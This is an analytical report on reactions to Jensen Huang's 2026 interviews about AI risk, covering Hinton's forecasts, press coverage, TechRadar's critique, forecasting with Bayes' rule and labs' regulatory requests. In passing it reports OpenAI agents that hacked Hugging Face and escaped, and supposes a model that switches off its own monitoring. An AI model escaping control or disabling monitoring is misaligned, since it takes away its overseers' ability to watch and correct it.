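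Huang cited Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists to show that Hinton is an unreliable forecaster. He had used the same example at the All-In Summit. Cantrill describes the advice as a prediction that radiology would cease to exist by 2021, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune, describes it as a declaration that AI would soon kill the profession. Both descriptions differ a little from what Hinton said at a 2016 conference in Toronto. He said people should stop training radiologists immediately because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic also quotes the hedge that many people leave out: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

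Hinton predicted how well machines would perform and also advised on training doctors. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, draws much the same distinction between the prediction and the advice. He recalls that Hinton spoke with extraordinary confidence and that neither of the other two AI researchers on stage objected.

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was plainly bad. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400 radiologists. Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, which suggests the profession was not dying. In November 2026, O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, found that they were still in demand. That article's headline also mentions a shortage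 of 600 workers, but this is weaker evidence because it refers to the technologists who take X-rays and operate scanners, not to the doctors who interpret the images.

Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. His claim that he meant only image analysis is a generous reading of his own words, since advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if reading images is most of the job.

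Huang's explanation of why Hinton's prediction failed is better than the use he makes of it. He distinguishes the purpose of a job from its tasks. A radiologist's purpose is to diagnose disease, and reading scans is one of the tasks. When AI speeds up the reading, hospitals can treat more patients and may need more radiologists. On this account, Hinton was wrong about the date and the effect on the profession, but AI is taking over the task he had in mind.

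The episode is a good reason to trust Hinton less when he sounds certain, especially about dates and about how a technical advance will affect the world outside the laboratory. It does not make his 10% estimate wrong, because he called the radiology forecast obvious, whereas 10% allows a 90% chance that the catastrophe never happens. One failure is also a small sample. A reader who halves the estimate because of that failure still puts the risk at 5%, which is far from dismissing it.

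Cantrill's argument is stronger than Huang's because it explains why Hinton's error might recur. Hinton understood deep learning but not what radiologists do all day, and Cantrill thinks that people who predict an AI catastrophe make the same mistake about nuclear weapons and viruses. Cantrill would rather ask specialists in those fields, and recommends a study by the research organisation RAND that did so.

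This does count against confident stories about how AI would kill everyone. It counts for less on whether people can keep control of very capable AI systems, a question much closer to Hinton's field than hospital staffing is. The RAND researchers deliberately consulted no AI experts because they wanted to avoid predicting how capabilities would develop. They looked at what an AI system would need to be able to do to cause extinction, so readers cannot learn from their study how soon one might be able to do it. Cantrill's test also counts against Huang, whose expertise is in computing too.

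Huang had a stronger case when he argued that predictions can do harm. He worried that young people who expect AI to take their jobs will see no point in going to university. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of forecasts that radiology was finished. Those confident but mistaken forecasts did real harm, though they were about jobs, not extinction.

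### Two different Huangs

On the day of publication, Axios and The Next Web presented almost opposite versions of the interview. In Scribner's Axios headline, Huang says "Enough predictions" and "unloads on AI doomsday fears". The article covers the Hinton exchange, the harm Huang sees in alarmism and his view that the doomers' track record is "literally horrible". Dina's article for The Next Web has "Don't ship the product" in its title and begins with containment, alignment and closing the labs, before turning to Hinton.

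Dina had argued four days earlier that Huang's position was hardening, citing his 0% remark to CBS. The Klein interview makes that less likely, because Huang said, much as he had at the All-In Summit, that companies without control should stop, and he was no more dismissive of the forecasts than before.

Semafor and Tom's Hardware followed on 24 September. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*, contrasted Huang's remarks with warnings that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just given the United Nations. Ruberry also reported the line about shutting down the labs, but only after the dismissal. Roach (2026), in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, put both the dismissal and the line about the labs into one long headline for Tom's Hardware. The headline is clumsy, but it represents the conversation more fairly than either part would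 alone.

The outlets also disagree about what Huang was calling a distraction. Semafor reported that he meant the fear of existential threats, and Roach's headline similarly refers to the fears of the frontier labs. TechSpot's subheading applies the word to calls for new AI rules. These are different opinions, because someone can think that talk of extinction distracts engineers from safety work and still want strict rules for that work. Roach's standfirst says that Huang is not opposed to regulation, which fits badly with TechSpot's subheading, although TechSpot's article also makes clear that he wants governments to apply existing laws.

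The two Chinese outlets built their reports around engineering. 董's Wallstreetcn headline combines Huang's two positions, roughly that doomsday talk about AI goes too far and that engineering can solve the safety problem. One subheading describes calling for regulation as a way of shirking responsibility, which overstates Huang's complaint. In 董's own text, Huang objects to companies that want exemptions from the law. 冷眸's headline is about China, but the summary and most of the passages on safety present Huang as someone who accepts the risks and objects to making them mysterious. 冷眸 prints many of Klein's follow-up questions, so readers can see that Huang moved from talking about withholding products to talking about closing labs only after Klein reminded him that the dangerous system was still an experiment.

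Huang argued that a lab must close if it cannot contain its experiments, but he evidently believes that competent engineers can contain them. Journalists who quote the first part of this argument portray him as prepared to shut down his own customers, while those who quote his confidence portray him as dismissing the danger. Cantrill calls the interview "something of a Rorschach test", in which people hear a dismissive or a reasonable Huang depending on what they already fear. That may be true of people who listened to all of it, but readers who relied on Axios had less to interpret, because Scribner's article does not mention containment, auditors or shutting labs.

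## What did TechRadar's "8 wild quotes" article argue, and does the argument hold?

On 25 September, two days after the Klein interview came out, the technology site TechRadar published an opinion piece by Lance Ulanoff that was more personal than the news reports. In the headline, TechRadar promises eight quotes from Huang's "latest interview" that show "how disconnected AI leaders are from the real world" and why that is "so dangerous".

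Judging by the date and headline, the interview is most likely Klein's, the newest long one at the time. The standfirst, "Nvidia's CEO would like everyone to stop scaring people", fits either Klein's interview or the CBS one. Huang told CBS that scaring people was unnecessary, as Hong reported, and he also complained to Klein about alarmism. This report does not establish which eight remarks Ulanoff chose, but his headline and opening paragraphs contain an argument clear enough to test against Huang's documented remarks.

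### The steps of the argument

Ulanoff opens by asking, "What happened to Jensen Huang?" He writes that Huang seems "about as disconnected as a person can be from other humans' life experiences". He would find this less worrying if Huang did not run the most valuable company in the world and supply the hardware behind AI. Huang founded Nvidia 33 years ago, has been a chief executive for decades and, according to Ulanoff, has been a billionaire since 1999. Ulanoff also describes him as "now firmly on the side" of developing and deploying AI rapidly with "little-to-no regulation".

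Together with the headline, this amounts to an argument in five steps:

1. Decades of wealth and command have cut Huang off from the way other people live.
2. He has great power over AI.
3. He wants AI to advance quickly under hardly any rules.
4. His disconnection is therefore dangerous.
5. What he said in the interview shows that AI leaders in general are disconnected.

Ulanoff seems to imply that Huang's fortune caused his disconnection, without quite saying so. The biography would add little to the passage otherwise. He is probably wrong that Huang was a billionaire in 1999, because Nvidia was a small company when it went public that year and Huang owned only part of it. The mistake would matter little, since Huang has certainly been very rich for a long time.

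### Does wealth explain what Huang thinks?

Ulanoff's own article contains the main problem with the first step. He writes that Huang is at odds with a growing number of people who want a pause or a slowdown, and that these include, "admittedly", some other billionaires and chief executives. If wealth and many years in charge made people dismiss the dangers of AI, those billionaires and executives should dismiss them too. Huang's fortune may still influence him, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

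Wealth also protects people from some harms much better than others. A billionaire can ignore a bad job market or a higher electricity bill, but he would die with everyone else if humanity went extinct. So the idea that Huang can be relaxed because other people will suffer for his mistakes is fairly convincing for jobs and energy, but weak for existential risk, the subject on which he has caused most offence.

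Living an ordinary life also doesn't tell anyone how likely extinction is. A nurse or a bus driver has no better basis than Huang for choosing between the 0% he gave CBS for 2030 and Hinton's 10%. Huang's figure is weak because of his evidence, and it would be just as weak if he lived an ordinary life.

To show that Huang is disconnected, a critic would need different remarks, ones in which he gets other people's lives wrong in ways they could correct. His comments to Klein about work come closest. Klein raised the fear of mass unemployment, and 董 reports that Huang pointed to the $500 billion of venture capital that had gone into AI companies in six months. Huang also argued that economists leave human ambition out of their models, and that ambition will turn the new technology into new industries and jobs.

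Huang's argument is a respectable forecast for the whole economy, and he could be right about the average worker in the long run. But it could still be useless to many workers who lose their jobs. Investment does not necessarily create jobs, and a new company may well hire different people, with different skills, in a different city.

A few of Huang's other remarks to Klein are similar. According to 冷眸, he compared AI to electricity and the internet and predicted that people will soon be able to know everything and get anything done. He also accepted that AI will increase fossil fuel use in the short term, but argued that it offers the best chance of reversing climate change because it will speed up investment in sustainable energy. The first remark is salesmanship, but the second is harder to classify because Huang acknowledged the harm before describing the benefit, though people who breathe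 the pollution may weigh the two differently.

### Better evidence from other appearances

The best support for Ulanoff's case comes from outside the Klein interview. In June, Huang spoke to the Associated Press in Sherman, Texas. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'*, Boak (2026) placed the interview in the context of public fears that rapid AI adoption would lead companies to lay off workers who might have no safety net. Huang advised everybody to use AI, saying, "Just go engage it." But trying the software won't solve the problem for most people who are afraid of losing their income.

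He also told Boak that society would adapt to AI as it had adapted to cars. People once portrayed cars as killing children, he said, and then the world changed its norms and built sidewalks and crosswalks. This is an odd example for someone trying to reassure people, because cars did kill children. Governments also had to plan and pay for sidewalks and crosswalks and protect them with traffic laws. Huang presented all this as the public changing its habits, and passed over how much of it was compulsory.

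Another example comes from Trump's call to the All-In Summit, in which the president also defended data centres. 龙玥 (2026), in *黄仁勋发声* (roughly, "Huang speaks out"), an article for Wallstreetcn, reports that Huang afterwards praised the president for holding his position when polls showed that most people opposed it, which Huang said took courage. Huang evidently knew that the public disagreed with him, but he treated its opinion as pressure for a leader to withstand, and gave no sign in that remark that he might learn something from it.

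A person can also lose touch because nobody around him dares to disagree. In November, The New York Times reported that Huang had long used humiliation as a management tool, according to *The dark side of Jensen Huang's genius* (O'Malley, 2026). More than a dozen current and former Nvidia employees told the newspaper that he had insulted and scolded his staff. If that is how he treats bad news, he probably hears less of it than he should. Ulanoff wrote before the report came out, and it concerns Huang's conduct at Nvidia, so it doesn't show whether Huang is wrong about AI.

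There is also evidence on the other side. Huang told Klein that he worried about young people who might give up on university because of gloomy forecasts. In an interview with the Singapore broadcaster CNA, he criticised chief executives who blame AI for layoffs and called their story "too lazy". Eric Hal Schwartz described the remark in TechRadar's June 2026 article *The AI industry’s latest hot take*. Huang asked how AI could have caused layoffs two years ago if it had become useful only six months ago.

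That is a good point about old layoffs, but if AI has recently become useful, executives who blame it for new ones may be telling the truth. Still, Huang was siding with workers who suspected that their bosses had given them a convenient excuse, which makes it unlikely that he is as disconnected as a person can be.

"Disconnected" describes Huang much better on employment than on catastrophe, where he mostly disagrees with people and gives his reasons. At the All-In Summit, he listed predictions that he said had failed. Besides the one about radiologists, 龙玥's list includes forecasts that AI would write 90% of code within six to twelve months and that half of all entry-level jobs would disappear within six to nine months. Huang also recalled that people had called GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, too dangerous to release.

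A run of failed forecasts is a reason to be sceptical of the next one, but a weaker reason than Huang thinks. Some of those forecasts may have been early rather than wrong, and a forecast of extinction can only come true once. Even so, he was arguing from a record that anyone can check. He also said that the safety passages in a recent post by Amodei deserved to be taken seriously, but that its predictions about the future lacked a scientific basis. A reader can think Huang is badly mistaken about those predictions without concluding that he has lost touch with reality.

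### How much can a few quotes prove?

A list of striking quotes is a poor guide to what Huang believes, because of how he talks. In an interview recorded in April and published in November, his biographer, Stephen Witt, said that Huang can be hard to follow and often contradicts himself (Pogue, 2026, *Jensen Huang is a Family Man*). One of Huang's friends told Witt that Huang is "thinking out loud" and does not try to stay on message as a politician would, and that he contradicts himself because a new thought has just occurred to him.

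This fits his remarks in September, when he called for maximum speed on one occasion and for closing labs on another. Any one sentence from him is therefore weak evidence of a settled position, especially without the question that prompted it. A writer looking for eight wild quotes in a long conversation with him will find them, whatever the rest of the conversation was like.

Witt's description can also support Ulanoff. Unrehearsed remarks are sometimes more revealing than prepared ones because communications staff haven't removed the parts that sound bad. Thinking out loud is also less appealing in a man whose passing thoughts may reach the president than in a colleague. But that is a complaint about carelessness, not disconnection, since a person can be careless about matters he understands very well.

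### Power over AI

The evidence for Ulanoff's second step is much stronger. Most of the industry depends on Nvidia's chips, although Google also trains models on chips of its own design. Huang has political influence too. In *Understanding Jensen Huang's AI optimism and how it influences President Trump*, a piece for the American public broadcaster NPR, Donevan, Ermyas and Summers (2026) describe him as "a relentless AI optimist with the president's ear".

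It is less clear what the influence has changed. Trump rejected new AI regulation for his own reasons, chiefly competition with China, and two people who already agree can talk often without either persuading the other. The NPR piece is about how their relationship could shape the future of AI, rather than what it has done so far. Boak reports that Democrats have criticised Huang for his closeness to the president, so at least some politicians think it matters.

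Huang also has power over supply. He does not decide what OpenAI or Anthropic trains, and he has no authority to close a lab that has lost control, but he could refuse to sell it chips. 董 paraphrases Huang as telling Klein that Nvidia would never hand its computing power to systems that humans had not helped to evaluate. If Huang meant his customers' models, this would be a remarkable condition of sale, and Klein's listeners would want to know how Nvidia enforces it. He may have meant only systems that Nvidia builds for itself.

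Ulanoff concludes that Huang's combination of power and disconnection from ordinary life is dangerous, but his argument doesn't establish this. A powerful man who is wrong about AI is dangerous however well he understands ordinary life, and if he is right, his distance from it does much less harm. The important question is therefore whether Huang is right, and his wealth doesn't settle that. Ulanoff would need to show where Huang's arguments about containment, liability and forecasting fail.

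This step can be repaired with an argument about incentives. Nobody can yet prove who is right about AI, so the public has to decide whose judgement to trust, and it is fair to ask what a person stands to lose. Huang gains if companies keep buying chips, and he will not need to look for work if his forecast about jobs is wrong. That is a sound reason to want someone else to check his claims about employment, but it would apply equally to a chief executive who was humble and in touch.

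### "Little-to-no regulation"

The danger Ulanoff alleges depends on his summary of Huang's position, so each part of that summary needs checking. He is right that Huang favours rapid development. According to the summary of CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says we should go*, Huang tells technology companies to push forward despite warnings from industry leaders.

Huang's rule against releasing unsafe products limits deployment but not development. By treating the two as the same, Ulanoff attributes to Huang a view on deployment that Huang rejects, and misses the better criticism of Huang's view on development.

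The phrase "little-to-no regulation" is partly fair. Huang opposes new AI-specific laws, and existing laws do not require a lab to let anyone inspect a model before training continues. But 董 writes that Huang told Klein he was not against regulation as such. Huang also complained about labs seeking exemptions from existing law, which someone who wanted almost no regulation would presumably welcome.

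In June he went further, telling the Associated Press that AI needed some government regulation and safety standards, and that national security should be a priority too. This may support Ulanoff's "now", because by September Huang was speaking against new AI laws. But the two statements are compatible if Huang counts enforcing existing laws as regulation, which Boak's paraphrase does not rule out. Ulanoff's phrase therefore describes the probable effect of Huang's policy better than it describes what Huang asks for.

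### From Huang to "AI leaders"

The last step of the argument is the weakest. TechRadar's headline treats Huang's remarks as evidence about AI leaders as a group, but Ulanoff's opening paragraphs describe that group as openly divided. Ruberry's report the day before was about that division. A reader who took Huang's dismissal of the risks as typical of AI leaders would miss that those leaders were divided, which was the main fact about that week's argument.

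The division is not new either. In TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO, Jensen Huang*, Keumars Afifi-Sabet recalls that Altman and Bill Gates were among those who warned in 2023 that AI could lead to human extinction, and he calls Huang a notable absentee from that group. In his June article, Schwartz described the same division over jobs. He wrote that AI leaders "cannot seem to agree on what happens next" and contrasted Huang, who expects people to work alongside AI, with Amodei, who has warned that it could take over most white-collar roles.

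Ulanoff could reply that people who disagree about speed may still share a blind spot. Executives on both sides are making decisions about other people's work and safety, and very few of those people have a say. A chief executive who says his product may destroy most office jobs, and keeps building it, is not obviously more in touch than one who says it will create more jobs than it destroys. This may well be true, and it would make a better article than one about Huang alone, but it needs evidence about Amodei, Altman and the others, which eight quotes from Huang can't supply.

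Huang is also an unusual choice to represent AI leaders. Nvidia is mainly a supplier to the frontier labs, so he doesn't face their daily decision about whether to train the next model. His apparent detachment may reflect a supplier's outlook rather than that of AI leaders in general.

### Two headlines

TechRadar has used two versions of the headline. One includes the claim about "disconnected" AI leaders, and the other includes the phrase "why they should concern you", where "they" presumably means the quotes. The second is easier to defend because it requires only that Huang is powerful and may be wrong about something important. The first also requires a judgement about his character and a generalisation to his peers.

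The milder version also fits the opening paragraphs better, because they focus on Huang. Ulanoff writes that Huang's disconnection "wouldn't be so concerning" without his power, and mentions other executives mainly as people who disagree with Huang. The claim about AI leaders in general appears in the headline, which an editor may have written, as editors often do, but it is still the version of the argument that most people will have seen.

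### TechRadar's articles in June

TechRadar had been much kinder to Huang three months earlier. Afifi-Sabet's piece belongs to a quote-of-the-day series featuring well-known technology figures. The quote comes from the podcast *No Priors*, where Huang complained that respected people had done "a lot of damage" with stories about the end of the world. He said he appreciated that many people grew up enjoying science fiction, "but it's not helpful".

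This is almost the same complaint that TechRadar mocked in its September standfirst. Afifi-Sabet took it seriously and partly endorsed it. He wrote that Huang was "correct" to suggest that current AI was too primitive, and needed too much human help, for people to lose control of it. But he also warned that agents could give attackers new ways into a company's systems.

The reassurance that Afifi-Sabet endorsed in June was harder to accept by September, when Klein questioned Huang about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. The hack fell far short of AI permanently escaping human control, but agents that need constant help from people do not do such things.

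Schwartz also broadly agreed with Huang. He thought that blaming AI for layoffs was too simple, and he listed other causes, such as overhiring during the pandemic and slowing growth. He did find it ironic that Huang, who would probably profit from presenting AI as unstoppable, was telling executives to take responsibility for their own decisions. This is less ironic than Schwartz suggests, because Huang sells more chips if the public accepts AI, and people accept it more readily when they don't blame it for layoffs.

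The change of tone does not mean that TechRadar changed its position. The three articles had three different writers, two of them freelance contributors, and only Ulanoff's is labeled "Opinion". Their subjects also differ, since Schwartz was writing about layoffs rather than catastrophe. But the June articles make Ulanoff's opening question about what had happened to Jensen Huang look strange, because Huang's position on existential risk had not changed much. TechRadar's readers had already seen him dismiss that risk in an article that said he had a point.

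## Which quotes drew the most criticism, and does it hold?

Huang's "0% chance" remark drew the most criticism, followed by his call to go "as fast as we can", but neither drew much. Most reporters quoted him without objecting, so it helps to count the articles that repeated a remark separately from those that criticised it.

The table below covers nineteen articles. Ten are about the CBS interview: those by IANS, Kumar, Shilov, Hussein, TMZ, Revell, Hong and 小金牙, the Free Press Journal's second article, and Dina's analysis of 19 September. The other nine are about the Klein interview: Dina's report of 23 September, the articles by Scribner, 冷眸, 董, Ruberry, Roach, TechSpot and Cantrill, and *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (roughly, "Huang rebuts AI godfather Hinton") by the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026).

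An article counts as repeating a remark if its headline, summary or quoted passages contain it, even in paraphrase, so the repetition figures are minimums. An article counts as criticising a remark if the writer objects to it or mocks it. The count excludes CBS News, whose reports are the source of the quotes, and includes each story only once, however many sites carried it.

| Remark | Interview | Articles that repeat it | Articles that criticise it |
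|---|---|---|---|
| There is a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030 | CBS | 9 of 10 | 3: Dina, and Shilov and TMZ in jokes |
| The industry should go "as fast as we can" | CBS | 7 of 10 | 1: Dina |
| Labs without control should not ship, or should close | Klein | 6 of 9 | 0 |
| Hinton's 10% estimate has no basis in science | Klein | 5 of 9 | 0 |
| People who warn of the end of the world have ulterior reasons | CBS | 3 of 10 | 0 |
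| The labs want relief from existing laws | Both | 1 of 10 (CBS), 2 of 9 (Klein) | 0 |

The table omits Ulanoff's article because its headline condemns eight quotes at once. Counting it would add one critic to each of up to eight remarks, most likely from the Klein interview, and could give some of them as many critics as the speed remark.

The critics are not all independent of one another. Shilov's joke and Ulanoff's article both come from Future, which publishes Tom's Hardware, TechRadar and PC Gamer. (PC Gamer's article is about Trump's call to the All-In Summit, so it isn't in the count.) Dina is the only writer in the table who argued against Huang at any length.

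Surprisingly, Huang's charge of ulterior reasons drew no objection. It was the most insulting thing he said to CBS, and Fortune put it at the front of a headline. Perhaps reporters find it easier to tease him about a number than to defend the honesty of executives whose motives they, like Huang, can't know.

### Why forecasters avoid zero

Dina called zero "a strong number" and noted that the labs don't use it. They publish safety frameworks, risk estimates and capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a lab takes extra precautions), all based on the assumption that nobody knows for certain what a new model will do.

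There is also a mathematical reason to avoid it. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. If p is the probability someone starts with, a is how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and b is how likely it would be if the claim were false, then:

new probability = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 0.1% chance that an AI catastrophe is on its way, and Ben puts the chance at exactly zero. Then a lab loses control of a system. Both agree that such an accident had a 50% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 1% chance if it isn't. Ann's estimate rises to about 4.8%, and after a second, independent accident of the same kind it rises to about 71%. Ben's estimate stays at zero no matter how many accidents happen, because zero times any number is zero.

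A forecaster who means a literal 0% must therefore ignore any later evidence. That is sensible for a contradiction in terms, but not for an event in the world. Ann can be almost as relaxed as Ben today and still change her mind in time.

Huang surely didn't mean that no evidence could change his mind. People can say there is "no chance" of rain and still reconsider when they see a dark cloud. He also told Klein that labs that cannot contain their experiments must close because the damage to humanity would be too great. This doesn't quite concede that the world could end, since damage can be terrible and still fall far short of that, but it suggests that evidence about AI could change his mind.

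The 2030 date also supports a charitable reading. Axios reported on 10 September that when Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". This is probably where Huang's 2030 came from. If so, he was bluntly answering a forecast with a deadline only about four years away. The forecast "within ten years" in 小金牙's Chinese account of the CBS interview could be a translation of "within the decade". In that case, Huang's rejection of it also extended only to 2030, not 2036.

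Many people who worry about AI would also give a low figure for 2030. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% is about the coming decades. If that means thirty years, and the 10% is spread evenly across them, the risk in the first four years is a little over 1%. The risk would more likely be smaller at first and grow as the systems improve, though nobody knows how quickly. So a person could accept Hinton's 10% and still agree with Huang that 2030 will very probably not be the end of the world.

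But rounding that small number down to zero matters. A chance of 0.4% rounds to 0%, but 0.4% of eight billion people is 32 million. People in other fields wouldn't round away a risk to that many lives. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how seriously to take a small chance of an enormous loss, and Huang assumes an answer by leaving that chance out.

An obvious objection to the charitable reading is that it leaves every later year open, which is the point of Shilov's "What about by 2031?" and of TMZ's joke about the next four years. The objection is fair to the sentence Huang spoke to Kent, but too kind to him as an account of what he believes. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan in an earlier interview that an AI doomsday is "never going to happen", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang tells Joe Rogan*, and his "complete nonsense" remark in July had no date either.

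This makes the defence that Huang was speaking loosely much less useful. It excuses one sentence on CBS, but he has made a stronger claim elsewhere, and he would need a stronger argument for "never" than for "not by 2030". Pointing out that the other side has no science is not such an argument. The criticism of the 0% remark therefore holds, though it applies better to his general view than to the 2030 date.

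Hinton had made a much more modest claim about a week before the CBS excerpt. He told Business Insider that the probability of AI wiping out humanity is hard to estimate but not zero, and that 10% seemed a reasonable guess, although nobody really knows how to produce a good one, 快科技 reports. "Not zero" needs far less evidence than 10% or 0%, because one plausible way AI could wipe out humanity is enough to support it, and refuting it requires ruling out all of them.

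### Going fast and shipping early

Dina made two complaints about the speed remark. The better one is that going as fast as possible and never shipping early are different claims, because the second limits only what a company releases.

A company can usually go as fast as it can and still keep its promise not to release unsafe products. For example, a lab might finish training a model in March, plan to release it in June and discover in May that the model sometimes switches off its own monitoring. Under Huang's promise about unsafe products, the lab would not release it in June. But if the lab is going as fast as it can, it has probably already started training the successor, perhaps with the same methods and the same hidden fault. The lab could then follow both of Huang's rules and still end up with a stronger system that has the same problem.

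Speed also makes it harder to judge whether a model is "ready". No test proves that a general-purpose model is safe in every situation, so somebody has to decide when the testing is good enough. If that person also has a deadline, the company may technically keep its promise never to ship early while lowering its standard for "ready". Huang did say that compromising safety "can't happen", so he saw at least part of this problem, but he didn't say how a company in a hurry should avoid fooling itself.

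Dina's other complaint, that Huang had hardened his position, is much weaker. It relies on a contrast with his advice that companies should pause if they felt out of control. The headlines date that advice to August or "weeks ago", but the text itself mentions the All-In Summit, where he gave it only four days before CBS released the excerpt. Huang had also already told Rogan that doomsday will never happen, so ruling out extinction for 2030 was not a more extreme position.

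Dina also exaggerates the difference between the two remarks. The analysis calls the advice to pause "close to what the pacing proposals ask for", and going as fast as possible "the opposite of it". But advocates of pacing want labs to slow down before anyone loses control, and preferably together. Huang was talking about a single company that already feels it has lost control. Most companies never feel that way, or don't admit it, so his advice would leave nearly all of them going as fast as possible, which is consistent with what he told Kent.

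The summary above Dina's article warns that the shift "is being read from an excerpt". The warning was justified, since the broadcast added "not faster than we should" and Huang went further still when he spoke to Klein about closing labs. Dina was right about what the speed remark leaves out but misjudged the direction in which Huang was moving.

### Who gains from fear, and who gains from calm?

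Huang told Kent that people who warn about the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", but said he didn't know what the reasons were. Eight days before the excerpt, at the Goldman Sachs conference, he had suggested that fear works as advertising. Axios quotes him asking, "Who doesn't want their market to be hysterical about their product", with customers lining up around the corner for it.

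The idea is reasonable for computer security. A model that can break into systems can also help defend them, so a frightening announcement may bring in buyers. The idea is less convincing for extinction. A company that says its product might kill everybody tells customers the product is powerful, but also invites governments to take it away.

Investors may be harder to frighten. Siobhan Kennedy of the British broadcaster Channel 4 News wrote in November that if the AI boom collapses, Anthropic's new shareholders can't complain that Amodei didn't warn them. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) linked to a report that Anthropic's value had risen above $2 trillion in its stock market offering. Years of dire warnings had evidently not put buyers off, which is consistent with Huang's theory but doesn't show that the warnings raised the price.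 Buyers may have liked the product and ignored the warnings.

Coxon had answered the charge the same week Huang made it at Goldman Sachs, writing in his post about the people who build AI, "This is not a marketing stunt." He was in a good position to know whether his former colleagues meant what they said, and he no longer had a job at Anthropic to protect. Huang later praised Coxon's courage but never explained why he disbelieved his statement that it was not a stunt.

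Nvidia is open to the same suspicion. In the Klein interview, 董 reports, Huang said that the world might need a billion times as much computing as before. He also said that a one-gigawatt AI factory (his term for a data centre that runs AI models) costs $50 billion to build and could be rented out for $40 billion to $50 billion a year. At that rent the owner would recover the building cost in little more than a year, before paying for electricity and staff. This works only if AI companies keep renting all the capacity that anyone builds. If pacing reduced their demand, some data centres would stand idle and the next ones would need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

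Dina reports that Huang told Klein alarmism was hurting the industry. Months earlier, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had described Huang as "doubtless talking his agenda and book", meaning that his opinions favour his own investments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, was discussing a different interview, but his criticism applies equally well to the September remarks.

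None of this shows that Huang is wrong. A company that sells chips would probably tell the public to stay calm whether AI were safe or dangerous, and a lab that wanted attention or favourable rules would likewise sound the alarm in either case. When someone would make the same statement whether or not it was true, it is no evidence either way, because a and b in Bayes' rule are equal and the listener's probability stays the same.

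Huang's charge doesn't account for his own commercial interest. If such an interest is a reason to disregard the labs' warnings, it is also a reason to disregard his reassurance, and the listener has to look at the arguments and the record of accidents instead. His financial interest matters much more for the 0% figure than for his account of how the OpenAI agents escaped. An engineer can check that account without trusting him, but no one can check the figure because he gave no calculation, so anyone who accepts it is relying on his judgement.

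People deserve more trust when they speak against their own interest. A chief executive who asks for rules that would slow down his company seems to be doing that, which counts somewhat against Huang's suspicion. It would count for more if the rules were certain to hurt the company. But Axios noted in its July interview with Huang that critics think the labs' campaigns in Washington could entrench them, since a large company can afford inspections that a small rival can't.

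By the same test, Huang's most credible remark in September was the one about shutting labs down, because a closed lab buys no chips. He may have thought the condition would never be met, which would make the remark low-risk, but he had no commercial reason to make it.

### What the labs had asked for

Huang attributed a more specific motive to the labs when he told Kent that they were asking "to be relieved of the laws we do have". The reported requests do not fit this claim well. The proposals Hong attributes to Amodei would add checks, and so would the stronger safeguards that IANS says Altman and others had also called for. In their letter, the employees asked for help with pacing, not immunity.

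Huang could still be right that the labs were "not asking for more laws" if the standards and evaluators were to be voluntary, since a voluntary scheme needs no statute. But then he would be complaining that the labs were asking for too little regulation, which is odd for someone who opposes new AI laws.

His claim is stronger for antitrust law, which he named in the Klein interview. Labs that agree to delay their best models could look like a cartel even if their only aim is safety, so they have good reason to want official permission first. Permission for one safety agreement is relief from existing law, as Huang said, but it is much narrower than his words suggest. A government could also attach conditions, such as publication of the agreement or a fixed end date.

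Labs would not need that permission if a law required all of them to slow down, but Huang also opposes new AI laws. He has therefore rejected both of the obvious ways competitors could slow down together. The remaining option is for each lab to stop alone, which the employees who signed the letter had said competition made very difficult.

Huang's claim has very little support when it comes to product liability, the other law he named to Klein. None of the requests above depends on an exemption from it, and neither Dina nor 董 quotes him naming a lab that wanted one. If Huang remembered a chief executive asking for one, he had good reason to name the person, because a lab that warned of catastrophe while asking not to pay for the damage would deserve strong suspicion.

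Huang's explanation of the labs' motives also kept changing. In July he said that some companies wanted regulations that favoured them. On 10 September he said they were preparing to launch security products, and in the CBS interview he said they wanted to escape the law. Different companies can have different motives, and one company can have several, but a suspicion that stays the same while the alleged motive changes is difficult to test. Huang seems to have been surer that the labs were insincere than of any particular reason for it.

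### Hinton's replies from October to December

Coverage returned to Huang's remarks in the last three months of the year, mostly because Hinton answered him. The Guardian published an interview with Hinton on 13 October. Three days later, *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), in The Next Web, presented part of that interview as a reply to Huang's comment to Klein: "All of his predictions have been wrong."

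Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific and was pointing to a serious risk. If people heard that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, they wouldn't get on it. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks 10% is too low to worry about. But Huang's complaint was that nobody had any basis for the number, and a passenger would want to know whether it came from a mechanic who had checked the brakes or from someone who was guessing.

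Still, the exact number matters less than Huang's attack implies. Most passengers would also refuse a bus with a 2% chance of crashing, so Hinton's advice would be the same even if his number were five times too high. The comparison fails in another way, because a passenger can wait for the next bus, whereas people who give up a powerful AI system also give up any medicines or other benefits it might have brought. Huang could fairly object that Hinton left out those benefits, but he would then be weighing them against a risk he had put at zero.

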